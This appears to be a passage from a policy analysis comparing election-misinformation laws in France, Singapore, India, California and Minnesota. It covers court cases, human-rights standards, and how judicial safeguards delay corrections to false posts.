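Under a French law of December 2018, judges rather than ministers decide whether a claim is false. In roughly the three months before a national or European election, a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with a sufficient interest can ask a court to stop a false claim from spreading online, and the judge has 48 hours to rule.

To meet the French law's conditions, a claim must be inaccurate or misleading and likely to distort the vote, and somebody must be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, such as bots or paid promotion. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law only on the understanding that both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious. It also excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations.

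The first request, in May 2019, concerned a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, wrote that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff during the May Day protests. Videos suggested that protesters had entered the grounds to escape tear gas and police. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to make Twitter remove the tweet before the European elections.

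The court refused on 17 May. It found the tweet exaggerated but based on a real intrusion into the hospital grounds. The politicians had not shown that anyone was spreading it artificially, and other news coverage had given voters a chance to judge the claim for themselves.

The same legal limits that protected a minister's exaggeration would protect an exaggeration by one of his critics, but they would also protect a wholly invented AI video if it spread because ordinary people believed and shared it. Singapore's broader definition of falsity would probably have allowed a correction to Castaner's tweet, but only a minister could have ordered one.

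### The human-rights standard

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to restrict speech only through a clear law, for a recognised purpose such as public order, and by means that are necessary and proportionate. In a 2017 joint declaration on "fake news", free-expression experts from the United Nations and regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa said that vaguely worded general bans on false news are incompatible with this standard and that governments should abolish them. Singapore has not joined the covenant.

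Regional bodies have taken a similar view. In 2018 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS told the Gambia to repeal its criminal laws on false news, sedition and libel, and in 2019 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for the repeal of false-news offences. These positions mainly concern bans and criminal penalties. A correction notice that leaves the original up is easier to defend as proportionate, but the objections to vague definitions and to criminal penalties for refusing to comply still apply.

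In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered a correction ordered by judges. Polish election law gave courts 24 hours to decide complaints about false campaign material. During a local election in 2006, the courts ordered a candidate, Zenon Brzeziński, to stop distributing a booklet, correct it and apologise. The European court found that this violated his freedom of expression, because the Polish courts had quickly classed his criticisms as lies without giving adequate reasons. An independent judge with only a day to decide and a loose test to apply can thus make the same mistake as a minister.

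### Which safeguards cost time

The table compares the safeguards in the laws that reached court.

| Law | Who decides first | What they must find | Protection for satire and opinion | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's POFMA | A minister | A false statement of fact on any reasonable reading, and a public interest in acting | Opinion is outside the law, but an implied claim can count as fact | Upheld |
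| India's fact-check rule | A government unit | "Fake, false or misleading" content about the government | None in the rule's wording | Struck down |
| France's 2018 law | A judge | An obvious falsehood, spread artificially and on a massive scale, with an obvious risk to the vote | Opinion, parody and exaggeration are excluded | Upheld, but the first request failed |
| California's AB 2839 | A judge, after a lawsuit | Deceptive content, malice and likely harm | Satire needs a large label | Struck down |
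| Minnesota's deepfake law | A criminal court, after a prosecution | A realistic fake, knowledge and intent | Unbelievable fakes are outside the law | Still enforceable, with its constitutionality undecided |

Requiring a judge's approval before anyone acts causes the clearest delay. Even if a request reached a French judge the moment a post went up, a ruling 48 hours later would come too late for most Facebook posts. Based on the half-lives given earlier, only about 2.5% of their engagement would remain, compared with about 85% of a YouTube video's views. Real requests take longer because somebody has to notice the post and prepare a case.

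Proving how a claim is spreading can take even longer. Evidence of bots or payments is usually in a platform's records, and a candidate can't collect it over a weekend. Intent is similarly hard to prove when the maker is anonymous. Both requirements make sense before a court punishes someone, but they are less useful before a platform attaches a correction, because a false claim misleads readers whether or not the poster meant to deceive them.

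A narrow definition of falsity and an exception for satire need not delay a response much, and may even speed it up, since officials can drop arguments over tone and implication and concentrate on claims they can check. But some misleading insinuations, like those the Singaporean judge found in Jom's article, would go uncorrected.

Judicial review after an order doesn't delay the first response. The law could let officials act immediately but make each order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days. A wrongful notice would then disappear sooner than under Singapore's system, where the recipient has to challenge the order.
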